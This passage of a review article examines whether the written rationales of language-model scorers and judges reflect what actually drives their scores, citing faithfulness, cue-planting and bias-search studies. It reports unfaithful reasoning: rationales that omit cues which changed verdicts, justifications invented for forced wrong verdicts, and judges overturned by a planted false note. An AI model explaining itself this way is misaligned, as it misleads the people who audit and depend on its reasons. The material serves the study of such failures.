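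A researcher can't get both *a* and *b* from a single acknowledgment rate for all rationales. They could estimate the two by scoring the same articles repeatedly under different outlet names, then counting mentions of the outlet separately for articles whose average scores changed and those whose didn't. Those estimates would apply only to that scorer and prompt, and probably only to similar articles.

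## Does the score depend on the reasoning that was written?

Even when a scorer writes its reasons before giving a score of 28, that score may have been fixed before the writing began. Planted cues can't show whether this happened, because they test for influences that the rationale leaves out. To find out whether the written reasoning affects the score, researchers change the reasoning and keep the scored text the same.

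### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four tests of this kind. For the invented scorer, they would work as follows:

- **Cut the reasoning short.** The researcher keeps only the first part of the rationale, or none of it, and asks for the score at once.
- **Insert a mistake.** The researcher changes "attack a Republican governor's policy" to "praise" it and lets the model continue from there.
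- **Paraphrase it.** Another model rewords the rationale, which shows whether the score depended on its exact wording.
- **Replace it with dots.** This shows whether the model benefits only from the extra computation that a longer text allows.

If *r* is the original rationale, *r*′ the changed one and *s*(*x*, *r*) the score for text *x* after rationale *r*, then:

- dependence = average of |*s*(*x*, *r*′) − *s*(*x*, *r*)|

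The researcher should compare this with the average change between two runs that keep the same rationale, since scores vary anyway.

If the score stays at 28 when the rationale is removed, the score did not require it. The rationale could still be true, though, and redundant computation could hide the effect of deleting a reason. The result is also ambiguous when a mistake in the rationale doesn't change the score, because the scorer might rely on the sentence itself, which attacks the governor, and disregard the word "praise" in the rationale.

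Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, five of which are in the table. The middle columns show roughly what share of answers changed after a cut or a mistake in the written reasoning, averaged over the places where the cut or mistake could occur.

| Questions | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Effect of reasoning on accuracy (points) |
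|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| Logic exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| Text completion | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | +4.4 |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

On the logic exam, reasoning changed many answers but didn't improve accuracy much. Replacing the reasoning with dots never raised accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so any benefit seems to have come from the content of the reasoning.

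On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters was more likely than the largest model to change its answer after reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a capable model can often answer confidently without reasoning. Rating one short sentence for slant is probably more like answering an easy science question than solving an algebra problem, so a capable model's score may depend little on the reasoning it writes.

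### Answers that form before the reasons

Researchers can also follow a model's confidence as it reasons. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, measured the probability of the final answer after each step:

- *c*ᵢ = P(final answer | question, first *i* steps)

If *c*ᵢ starts high and stays flat, the model had probably already settled on its answer. On multiple-choice questions testing common sense, analytical reasoning and scientific knowledge, ordinary chat models changed their first answer after reasoning in 25% of cases. Two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, did so in 24%, but models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did so in 65%.

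The team also planted cues. In two of the imitation models, the reasoning often raised the probability of the cued answer step by step, even when it never acknowledged the cue. In the reasoning models, that probability was already high and stayed fairly flat, even when the reasoning acknowledged the cue. So a rationale can influence a score and still mislead the reader, as Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis also suggests. It can also acknowledge a cue without influencing the score.

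An early verdict can also change later. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, studied fact-checking with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in its whole answer over many passes instead of writing from left to right, so a researcher can watch the verdict form. LLaDA classified 500 real-world claims as supported or refuted, using evidence in the prompt. It settled on a verdict in the first few passes, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. But when Devasier made it fill in 90% of the justification before the verdict, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%, because errors in the justification changed verdicts that had been right.

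Devasier then forced wrong verdicts on LLaDA and had it write justifications. The justification supported the wrong verdict in 56% of cases, once with an invented date for Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the Supreme Court, and supported the right verdict in the other 44%. When LLaDA chose verdicts from these justifications, it was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% with justifications written by people. If the test included all of LLaDA's justifications, a model that followed every one would have scored about 44%, so 57.3% suggests strong dependence. This is one small model of an unusual kind, but the result shows that an early verdict doesn't make the later reasons irrelevant.

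Where the rationale is cut matters for the same reason. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that one type of written step had no causal effect on tasks with simple answers, and that a cut can leave enough text for the model to work out the same answer again. A researcher who cuts only the last sentence may therefore underestimate how much the score depends on the rest.

Evidence from rating tasks is more limited. *Beyond Scores* (2026) tested Themis and Prometheus, two models that rate summaries, on summaries with planted errors such as swapped names. In both models, the rating formed around layers 25 and 26 of 32. The prompt for Prometheus put the rating first, so an error could affect the rating before the model had written any reasons.

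Reasoning seems to change some toxicity scores, and not always for the better. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), models from the Qwen3 and GPT-5.4 families estimated what share of non-binary annotators would call a comment toxic. With reasoning, they tended to apply their own definition of toxicity instead, which lowered the estimates. This made the estimates more accurate where they had been too high without reasoning, and less accurate where they had been too low. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) had OLMo2-32B rate texts from 0 to 2 and found that its scores agreed better with people's when the score came before the explanation.

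### Fixing the evidence before the score

Some researchers try to make the score depend on written reasons by fixing the reasons first. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compared three procedures for choosing the better of two summaries:

- **Free judgment:** the model gives a verdict and a short explanation.
- **Criteria:** the model does the same, after an instruction to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
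- **Locked evidence:** the model first writes notes on each criterion, citing exact passages, without giving a verdict. It can't edit these notes later. Using only the notes, it then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion and adds up the scores to reach a verdict.

They built a new collection of 1,000 summaries and used five small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 as judges: Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the main comparisons, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have won. Two people each checked 100 pairs and judged 94 and 92 of them to be ties.

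The judges saw the pairs under five labelling conditions. The blind condition had no labels. The "true" labels credited the first summary to a language model and the second to traditional software, although a language model had written both summaries in these pairs. The flipped condition swapped the labels, and the placebo condition used credible-looking badges that carried no information. In the fifth condition, the judges gave a verdict under flipped labels and then saw the "true" ones. The table averages the five judges' results for the first four conditions.

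| Procedure | Labels | First wins | Second wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free judgment | none | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| Free judgment | "true" | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Free judgment | flipped | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Free judgment | placebo | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Criteria | none | 14% | 9% | 76% |
| Criteria | "true" | 79% | 7% | 14% |
| Criteria | flipped | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Criteria | placebo | 58% | 26% | 16% |
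| Locked evidence | none | 5% | 5% | 89% |
| Locked evidence | "true" | 6% | 5% | 89% |
| Locked evidence | flipped | 6% | 6% | 89% |
| Locked evidence | placebo | 6% | 6% | 89% |

When the "true" labels replaced the flipped ones, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under free judgment, 76% to 82% with criteria, and 5% to 22% with locked evidence.

Locked evidence was also the most resistant to changes in style. Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more confident. This moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards that summary under free judgment, 8% to 14% with criteria, and at most 2% with locked evidence. Judges given criteria were therefore easier to sway than judges given none, perhaps because a confident tone can pass for fluency.

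Most judges still chose the first summary after the labels were swapped, although a preference for the language-model label should have moved their verdicts to the second. Under free judgment, Mistral chose the first summary every time with either set of labels, yet changed 76% of its verdicts after the reveal. It may have been reacting to the correction itself. The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but the study doesn't establish that the judges chose summaries according to them.

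The measurements of the explanations are even weaker. When the labels changed but the verdict didn't, the average distance between the old and new explanations was 0.75 to 0.81. Under the study's formula, even unrelated explanations should be only about 0.5 apart, so these figures may be wrong.

The printed prompts also limit what the comparison can show. The criteria prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so it doesn't test the effect of writing criterion-by-criterion reasoning first. In the locked-evidence prompt, the labels are visible while the model writes its notes, and the summaries are still visible when it scores. Only an instruction prevents the model from using either. A stricter version would remove the labels before the model writes its notes, then have the scoring done in a new conversation that contains only those notes.

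Ties are also hard to interpret. They were usually the right answer here, but a judge that called every pair a tie would look perfectly resistant to labels. Adding up four whole-number scores can also produce equal totals by accident. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses the term "resolution loss" for the danger that a judge may resist irrelevant cues by becoming less sensitive to real differences. Tapwal and colleagues show that judges prefer language-model summaries to traditional ones almost every time, but they don't break this result down by procedure, so it is unclear how well locked evidence detects a summary that is really better.

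### A condition that an idle rationale can meet

Tapwal and colleagues also give a formal condition for faithfulness. If *x* is the evidence in the texts, *r* the explanation and *s* the verdict, the condition is:

- Pr(*s* | *x*, *r*) = Pr(*s* | *x*)

Under this condition, someone who knows the evidence should learn nothing more about the verdict from the explanation. The condition is meant to rule out explanations that carry hidden influences, but a rationale that does nothing also meets it. If a scorer added "I considered the wording carefully" to every score, that sentence would count as faithful because it gives no information about the score.

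A rationale that determines the score can fail this condition. Suppose a scorer runs repeatedly on the same text. In half the runs it discusses loaded words and then gives 28, and in the other half it discusses the policy and then gives 44. A reader who knew only the text would put the chance of a 28 at 50%, but would know the score after reading the rationale. The rationale fails the condition because the score depends on the reasoning. The study's judges ran at a setting meant to produce the same output every time. With the labels fixed, the prompt then determines the verdict, so any explanation meets the condition.

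The team tested "cue invariance" instead of testing this condition directly. Cue invariance requires the verdict and the measured properties of the explanation to stay the same when the labels change. The team calls this necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. It is a sensible requirement for a score, but a faithful explanation can fail it. For example, a scorer that marks down an outlet's articles and says so gives a true explanation but is not cue-invariant.

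### Computing the score from yes-or-no answers

A researcher can guarantee that a score depends on stated parts by having software calculate it from them. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) did this to evaluate how Qwen3.6 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. Three other models, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo-V2.5, compared each description with the evidence behind it and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the description criticised the party's stance, added emotionally charged language or softened the party's rhetoric.

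A fixed rule turned the majority answer to each question into a pass or a fail, and the score in each area was the share of passes. The questions covered only what a description did, and the rule determined whether that was good. For example, committing to a definite party position was a pass when the evidence was clear and a fail when the evidence was vague.

The same approach could work for the invented sentence, "The Republican governor's reckless scheme will gut rural hospitals." The scorer answers five questions:

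| Question | Weight | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text use loaded words about the politician or policy? | 12 | yes |
| Does it state a disputed prediction as fact? | 10 | yes |
| Does it accuse the politician of bad motives? | 12 | no |
| Does it insult the politician personally? | 8 | no |
| Does it tell readers how to vote? | 8 | no |

With *a*ᵢ = 1 for yes and 0 for no, and *w*ᵢ for the weights, the score for criticism of a Republican is:

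- score = 50 − Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ = 50 − (12 + 10) = 28

For criticism of a Democrat, the software would add the total instead. An editor who neutralises the loaded words can now expect a score of 40 if the other answers stay the same. An editor who thinks the prediction is not in dispute can challenge that answer, which is worth 10 points.

The weights still need to be justified. Peters and colleagues weight all questions equally, and acknowledge that a minor unsupported detail therefore counts as much as an invented central argument. They also did not compare the judges' answers with people's.

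Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, use weights to check a verdict rather than to produce it. Each comparison of two responses on a criterion gets a value from −1 to 1, where positive values favour the response the judge chose. The check assumes the worst value the rationale allows. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and style 0.4, and the rationale establishes an advantage of at least 0.5 in accuracy but doesn't mention style. The worst case is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, so the stated reasons don't guarantee the verdict. If the rationale also established a tie on style, the result would be 0.3 and the verdict would follow. The check finds gaps in an argument, but a judge could pass it by choosing first and then writing comparisons that fit.

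### Hidden causes behind each answer

The main objection to computed scores is that the same problem applies to the answers used to compute them. The calculation fully explains how five answers became 28, but not why the scorer answered "yes" to the second question. The outlet's name may have led the scorer to treat the prediction as disputed.

*Polistemics* gives some reason for this worry. Its judges reasoned before answering but returned no explanations. When they judged whether a description softened the party's rhetoric, their individual pass rates ranged from 83% to 91%, and repeated runs disagreed on 18.2% of verdicts. The far-right AfD stood out most among the German parties on this question, and its result improved most when the researchers removed party names. Peters and colleagues attribute this to the models that wrote the descriptions. But the judges' prompt includes the original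 query, which normally names the party, so removing the name may have changed the judges' answers too.

Fixed evidence may also have been selected to fit a verdict the model had already reached. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studies the reasoning models write after researchers steer them to a different answer. It classifies this reasoning by whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. A fixed rule ensures only that the conclusion follows. Even with accurate notes and a correct calculation, the score can mislead, since a scorer could quote five left-leaning sentences from a long article and leave out five that lean right.

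Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, show that a judge can reach the wrong verdict even when it gathers its own evidence. Their judges could run code and query databases to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. A false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still failed the agent.

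A separate model classified 67% of these reversals by one Claude judge and 75% by another as over-trust, meaning that the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. A rule that computed the verdict from findings already on record could prevent many of these errors. It would not help when a judge invented support for the note or stopped checking as soon as it found a sign that the note was right, and smaller judges made all three kinds of error. The note might also start to influence the findings.

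Researchers can reduce selection by removing the outlet's name before the scorer takes notes and by requiring notes on every paragraph. They can also test the answers one at a time. If the score is a weighted sum, they can find the name's effect on the average score by multiplying its effect on each answer by that answer's weight and adding the results. Suppose the scorer calls the prediction disputed in 90% of runs under one outlet's name and 40% under another's, and its other answers don't change. The name then accounts for 10 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 5 points, all from the second question. The researcher now knows which question to rewrite, but not why the name matters.

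## Do rationales help people find what is wrong with a score?

When a scorer disagrees with human coders or departs from its instructions, a researcher needs to know where to look for the cause. Rationales can help only if they point to real causes often enough and readers notice faults instead of being persuaded to accept the score.

### Eight features drawn from GPT-4o's explanations

In their study of television news, Dutta and colleagues used rationales to work out what a scorer's results measured. They collected 408,464 episodes from Fox News, MSNBC, CNN, ABC, CBS and NBC, broadcast between January 2013 and March 2025, and cut them into about 3.5 million segments of roughly 800 words. GPT-4o scored 86,131 of these segments from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative) and gave a rationale of under 30 words for each score. The researchers then trained a small neural network to imitate the scores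 and used it to rate the remaining segments.

When the researchers read the explanations, they kept finding the same kinds of reason. One explanation cited criticism of Republican strategy on abortion, and another cited "crime spikes under Democratic leadership". The team condensed these reasons into eight features and had GPT-4o go through the transcripts again, with a different prompt, to mark which features were substantially present. They then fitted a linear equation:

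- predicted score = 50.4 + Σ β*ᵢfᵢ*

Here *fᵢ* is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if absent, and β*ᵢ* is the number of points associated with that feature when the others stay the same. The table gives these coefficients and the team's estimates of what they would be if people had labelled everything.

| Feature | GPT-4o's labels | Estimate for human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Support for Republican viewpoints | 17.1 | 21.4 |
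| Criticism of Democratic viewpoints | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| Blame on Democrats | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Support for Democratic viewpoints | −10.4 | −11.2 |
| Blame on Republicans | −9.1 | −10.6 |
| Criticism of Republican viewpoints | −8.2 | −10.6 |
| Inflammatory or derogatory language | 1.2 | −3.5 |
| Fact-based reporting | 0.0 | 2.1 |

To see how well the equation worked, the team calculated the share of the variance in scores that it explained on segments it had not been fitted to. If *s* is a segment's score, *ŝ* the prediction and *s̄* the average score, this share is:

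- *R*² = 1 − Σ(*s* − *ŝ*)² / Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²

The eight features, drawn from explanations of under 30 words, explained 73%. They did nearly as well as the neural network, which explained 80% and had far more information about the text because it works from a numerical summary of the whole transcript.

The features also showed differences between stations that a single score would not show. Fox News supported Republican viewpoints in 69.8% of its segments and criticised Democratic ones in 61.6%. MSNBC criticised Republican viewpoints more often than it supported Democratic ones, in 52.5% of its segments compared with 39.3%.

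Three research assistants scored 250 segments and marked the same eight features. Their average scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.92. In the estimates based on their labels, all six political features kept their direction and remained statistically significant. The equation also fitted the 250 segments better, with an *R*² of 0.85 instead of 0.76.

The team also had Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-v3.1 score and label the same 10,000 episodes that GPT-4o had rated. Some gave more extreme scores than GPT-4o and some gave milder ones, but all four reproduced the main differences between stations. The paper reports no regression for the four models, so the eight features may explain their scores better or worse than they explain GPT-4o's.

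### What the 73% leaves open

GPT-4o supplied both the scores and the feature labels. A host's name might lead it to treat a segment as conservative, give it a score of 75 and, when asked about features, mark support for Republican viewpoints. The equation would fit well even though the host's name had produced both answers.

The human labels only partly address this problem. They show that people's scores are also associated with people's feature labels, so the pattern is not unique to GPT-4o. But the same three assistants supplied both the scores and the labels, which are evidence about how people rate television, not about what influenced GPT-4o's scores. A more informative test would compare GPT-4o's scores with the assistants' feature labels, so that one model's overall impression could not shape both.

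The prompt did not name the station, but a transcript can contain the names of hosts and programmes. Dutta and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores agreed with people's about as well on segments broadcast after its training data ended, so it is unlikely that GPT-4o had memorised the right answers. But it would still have learned from its training data which way a programme like *Hannity* leans, and the name could affect its score. Averaging the residual, *s* − *ŝ*, by station could reveal this influence. If GPT-4o rates Fox segments consistently higher than their features predict, the cause may be the station or a feature missing from the list. Swapping the names in the transcripts would help to separate these possibilities.

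The study also did not compare these researchers with others who had not read the explanations. As the team points out, the eight features fit well-established ideas in political communication, such as praise for one's own side and attacks on the other. Another team might have listed the same features from textbooks. The explanations clearly supplied good hypotheses, but it is uncertain whether the researchers would have missed any of them otherwise.

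The coefficients also don't predict what an edit would do. The invented sentence about the Republican governor's reckless scheme criticises a Republican, blames him for harm and uses loaded words, so the equation predicts 50.4 − 8.2 − 9.1 + 1.2 = 34.3. Without the loaded words, the prediction falls to 33.1. Taken literally, this means that replacing "reckless" and "gut" would make the sentence look slightly more liberal, which is hard to believe. The team fitted the equation to long segments of television, where heated language tends to appear alongside other features, and the coefficients describe what occurs together in those segments.

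### A feature that pushes towards both ends

The coefficient of 1.2 for inflammatory language might suggest that GPT-4o pays almost no attention to it. But a scale from left to right can hide the effect of a feature that makes liberal texts look more liberal and conservative texts look more conservative. Here is an invented example:

| Text | Calm version | Inflammatory version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Republicans | 40 | 32 |
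| Attack on Democrats | 60 | 68 |

Inflammatory language lowers one score by 8 points and raises the other by 8, so its average effect on the score is 0. Its average effect on the distance from 50 is 8. A researcher can check for this by fitting the equation to that distance:

- |*s* − 50| = *a* + Σ *bᵢfᵢ*

Dutta and colleagues used distance from 50 to compare topics, and found abortion and immigration among the most partisan. They did not use it in their regression, though their data would allow that check. The shift in the human estimate from 1.2 to −3.5 doesn't settle the question, because its standard error is 2.5 and it is measured on the same left-to-right scale.

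Fitting separate coefficients for inflammatory attacks on each party would also help, because distance alone doesn't show whether the scorer treats the two sides alike. Suppose inflammatory language moved the scores of attacks on Republicans by 12 points and those of attacks on Democrats by 4. The average change in distance would still be 8, and a researcher who looked only at that figure would miss the unequal treatment. Both regressions are correlational, and heated segments probably also contain more partisan arguments. A large coefficient would therefore be a reason to test the effect of tone by editing some segments, but it wouldn't prove that tone changed their scores.

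### Searching without the rationales

Reading explanations can suggest only causes that the explanations mention. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated search that begins with the texts instead. Their paired job, loan and university applications came from this search, which works as follows:

1. Software groups the applications by similarity and picks 30 varied examples.
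2. A language model reads these examples, without seeing any decisions, and proposes features that might matter.
3. For each feature, the search produces two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the feature and one that removes it. A further check discards features whose edits change too much else, which removed 42% of the candidates.
4. The tested model decides on both versions, and the search looks for features that flip decisions more often in one direction than in the other.
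5. The search drops any feature that the model's reasoning cites as a factor in more than 30% of the flipped cases.

The search begins with a small batch of applications and adds more for the features that still look promising. Stopping early when a feature had clearly succeeded or had little chance of succeeding cut the cost by about a third.

In step 4, the search uses McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs where both decisions were the same. If *b* decisions flipped in the feature's favour and *c* flipped against it, the test statistic is:

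- χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose a bias scorer labels 1,000 articles "biased" or "neutral" with and without a feature. If adding the feature changes 60 labels from neutral to biased and 30 from biased to neutral, the statistic is (60 − 30)²/(60 + 30) = 10. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 0.16% of the time. Testing many features will produce some false positives, so each feature needs stronger evidence. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of features tested gives 0.25% for 20 features, which this result passes, and 0.1% for 50 features, which it fails.

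The search found effects of gender and race that earlier researchers had found by hand on the same set of CVs, as well as some effects they had not looked for. QwQ-32B chose Spanish-speaking applicants for interview 4 percentage points more often, although the job description did not mention languages. Two Gemma 3 models approved loan applications written in a formal tone 3.3 and 4.4 points more often than informal ones. This matters for bias scoring because Ryu and colleagues found that typos and informal spelling led weaker scorers to label as biased some answers they had called neutral.

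Arcuschin and colleagues tested how much the search misses by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain features, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret preferences and correctly set aside all 40 that the model stated in its reasoning. In the six failures, the software that checks for mentions wrongly counted ordinary financial reasoning as an admission of the preference. Five runs with Gemma 3 12B on the loan task all found an effect of gender, but only four found an effect of proficiency in English, so a single run can miss a real effect.

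The last step of the search discards influences that the model's rationales mention, because the search is meant to find hidden ones. By this measure, Grok 4.1 Fast had no hidden biases in university admissions, largely because its rationales mention race and gender so often. An influence that is mentioned can be just as much of a fault, so a researcher diagnosing a scorer would need to change this step to keep both mentioned and hidden influences.

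Arcuschin and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no decision with other measurements, but they did not test this. For a score from 0 to 100, a researcher could use the average difference between paired versions. If *d̄* is that average over *n* articles and σ is the standard deviation of the differences, the test statistic is:

- *t* = *d̄* / (σ / √*n*)

With an average difference of 2 points, a standard deviation of 8 and 400 articles, *t* is 2/0.4 = 5, which is strong evidence even after correcting for many features. A numerical scale can therefore detect small shifts that would rarely change a label.

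### Stereotypes in the reasoning and in the answer

Someone checking a rationale for problems will probably look for prejudice in it. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether biased reasoning goes with biased answers in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* They ran five small open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotypes. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, labelled each piece of reasoning as biased or unbiased.

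The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 for every model and every kind of bias. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. Rajwal and colleagues conclude that models that give biased answers do not always produce biased reasoning.

Their measure may understate the link because they counted every wrong answer as biased, including answers of "unknown" to questions whose answers were clear from the text. The correlation between two yes-or-no labels also can't reach 1 when one label is more common than the other. If 10% of the reasoning is biased and 30% of the answers are wrong, the correlation can't exceed 0.51, even if every piece of biased reasoning leads to a wrong answer.

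*BiasTrace* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, counting an answer as biased only if it is wrong and matches the stereotype. Its roughly 251,000 pieces of reasoning on BBQ questions come from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-120B. The two Qwen models answered wrongly 9.63% of the time, but only about one in thirteen of those errors matched the stereotype (0.72% of all answers). If the models tested by Rajwal and colleagues made similar errors, most of their "biased" answers had little to do with stereotypes.

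DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled each piece of reasoning for six behaviours. One was an unsupported assumption about a social group, such as that an obese man is too lazy to play a sport. Another was overthinking, in which the model repeatedly expresses doubt about its own reasoning or returns to the same options more than three times. DeepSeek's labels for both behaviours agreed well with human labels.

In the Qwen models' reasoning, overthinking was the strongest of these signs that a stereotyped answer would follow, and the length of the reasoning did not fully account for this. Assumptions about groups had no significant effect overall, but their odds ratio was 4.9 times as large on ambiguous questions as on questions that the text answered. They were therefore a useful sign on ambiguous questions, which produced nearly all the stereotyped answers.

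Reasoning was most likely to end in a stereotyped answer when it combined overthinking with either assumptions or outside claims about a group. The rate of stereotyped answers then reached 30%, more than 40 times the average. Because about 70% of such reasoning still did not end in a stereotyped answer, these signs are better for choosing which cases to check than for deciding which are wrong.

Ramineni and colleagues wrote these signs into a prompt for a language-model judge and compared it with existing methods of detecting biased reasoning. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and stereotyped answers ranged from 0.08 to 0.41 with the new prompt, and from 0.01 to 0.19 with the existing methods. They then had several small models answer each question eight times, removed the answers whose reasoning the judge had flagged, and took a majority vote among the rest. For Llama-3-8B, this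 cut the rate of stereotyped answers to 7.4%, from 12.4% with a vote among all eight.

However, the signs may not carry over to every task. On predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, the new prompt was better at finding the 20% of cases that contributed most to unequal treatment of Black and white defendants. An older prompt, which asked only for a bias rating from 0 to 5, was better at finding the top 5%.

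Two further experiments suggest that biased reasoning can contribute to errors as well as accompany them. *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) studied two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In one example, a Muslim and a Mormon flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. The model first wrote that it lacked the information, then brought up extremist groups and chose the Muslim. On questions about age, wrong answers had more stereotyped steps than right ones. Other models given the reasoning answered more accurately when the stereotyped steps were removed, though some of that gain may come from removing sentences that stated the wrong answer. Rajwal and colleagues similarly found that adding biased reasoning to a prompt made all five of their models less accurate, while unbiased reasoning generally made them more accurate.

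All this evidence comes from models answering questions. A bias scorer's rationale may quote a stereotype simply because the text contains one, so software that looks for stereotypes in rationales would need to separate the scorer's own assumptions from its descriptions of the text. For scorers, indecision may be a more practical sign of a problem. A rationale that keeps switching between calling a sentence liberal and calling it neutral is worth checking, though no study here has tested that rule on bias scores.

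### Do readers catch more errors?

A rationale could contain a clear sign of error and still persuade readers. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested how people respond to AI advice that is sometimes wrong. They asked 450 people in Germany to review a mock social media feed, report illegal posts and choose the part of the law each post broke. The illegal posts involved hate speech, banned symbols, incitement to crime or drug sales.

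One group saw a single suggested law with a short rationale, another saw arguments for and against several laws with none highlighted, and a third worked without AI. Each person with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and incorrect advice on the other. The table shows how often participants chose the right law.

| Form of advice | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
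| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

When participants received a single suggestion and it was wrong, more than half chose the wrong law. Wrong suggestions misled them most when they named a closely related law, while irrelevant laws were easier to reject. People who read a bias scorer's rationale may likewise notice an absurd reason but accept one that is nearly right.

Which form of advice is better depends on how often the AI is correct. If *a* is the share of correct advice, the two forms do equally well when:

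- 86.7*a* + 46.0(1 − *a*) = 82.0*a* + 74.0(1 − *a*)

This gives *a* = 0.86, so on these figures the single suggestion produces more correct reports only if the AI is right more than 86% of the time. The exact threshold is uncertain, because the difference between 86.7% and 82.0% could be due to chance. The median decision time is also longer with arguments on both sides, at 236 seconds compared with 204.

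The experiment doesn't show that the rationale itself misled people, because no group saw a suggestion without a rationale. The highlighted answer alone could have caused the errors. Neither form of advice made a reliable difference to the quality of the reasons participants wrote in their own reports.

Written reasons can help people more than a bare verdict if they point to what an earlier judgement missed. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) asked 232 people to judge whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of a large and varied group of annotators. Participants always saw a label from one subgroup of those annotators, college-educated Asian millennial women, and sometimes received further help.

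They were right 49.8% of the time with no further help, 48.2% with a trained model's prediction but no reasons, and 48.0% with a list of features from an existing method, which finds features that predict toxicity but does not use the earlier label. Accuracy rose to 60.9% with features from a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained to find evidence the earlier label did not reflect.

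Those features were not a scorer's own reasons, and the earlier label came from people. But the result suggests that a rationale would help readers find errors better if it gave evidence against the score. With most prompts, a scorer justifies its score, so readers get the case for accepting it. A researcher could instead have a different model read the text and the score and list the strongest evidence against the score.

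Neither experiment compares a score and its rationale with the same score alone. A direct test would give readers a mix of right and wrong scores, show rationales to half of the readers, and count how often each group challenged each kind of score. Counting challenges to both kinds matters because a rationale can make people more suspicious in general. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scores are wrong, and rationales raise the share that readers challenge from 40% to 50% for wrong scores and from 10% to 20% for right ones. Readers would find 10 more errors but also challenge 90 more correct scores.

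### A diagnostic routine

These results suggest a way to use rationales for finding faults without trusting them. Suppose a scorer rates one outlet's articles 9 points further left, on average, than trained coders do. The researcher could proceed as follows:

1. **Read rationales in bulk.** The researcher takes 50 rationales from articles where the scorer and the coders disagree most and 50 from articles where they agree. Without the second group, it is impossible to tell which reasons are unusual. In this case, criticism of Republican politicians appears in 30 of the first group and 12 of the second. The researcher also notes indecision, unsupported assumptions and anything that should not matter, such as the authors' names that turned up in DeepSeek R1's reasoning about literary quality.

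2. **Form a hypothesis that could fail.** The scorer may treat any criticism of a Republican as liberal, even when the criticism comes from the right. If so, an attack on the governor for raising taxes should score about as low as an attack for cutting hospitals. If the scorer takes account of the argument, the attack over taxes should score higher. The researcher writes down both predictions, and how large a difference would count, before seeing any new scores.

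3. **Edit the text.** One version of the invented sentence becomes "The Republican governor's reckless scheme will raise taxes on every family." The party, the loaded word and the outlet's name stay the same. The researcher makes similar edits to a sample of real articles and has someone else check that they changed only the grounds for the criticism.

4. **Score every version again.** Each version gets repeated scores in new conversations. Suppose the hospital version averages 28 and the tax version 30. That supports the hypothesis, so the researcher changes the instructions to say that criticism of a party counts as slant only according to the position it supports. On new articles, the gap between the scorer and the coders falls from 9 points to 5. The researcher also checks distances from 50, in case the new instructions have made scores more extreme at both ends.

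5. **Search for causes that the rationales do not mention.** Nothing in the rationales accounts for the remaining 5 points. The researcher, or a language model that has seen only the articles, lists other candidates, such as the outlet's name, the writer's name, informal spelling and the article's length. Each gets its own paired test, with a stricter threshold because there are several. Removing the outlet's name raises the scores by 4 points, although no rationale had mentioned it. The researcher removes the name from the prompt and confirms the improvement on articles that played no part in the search.
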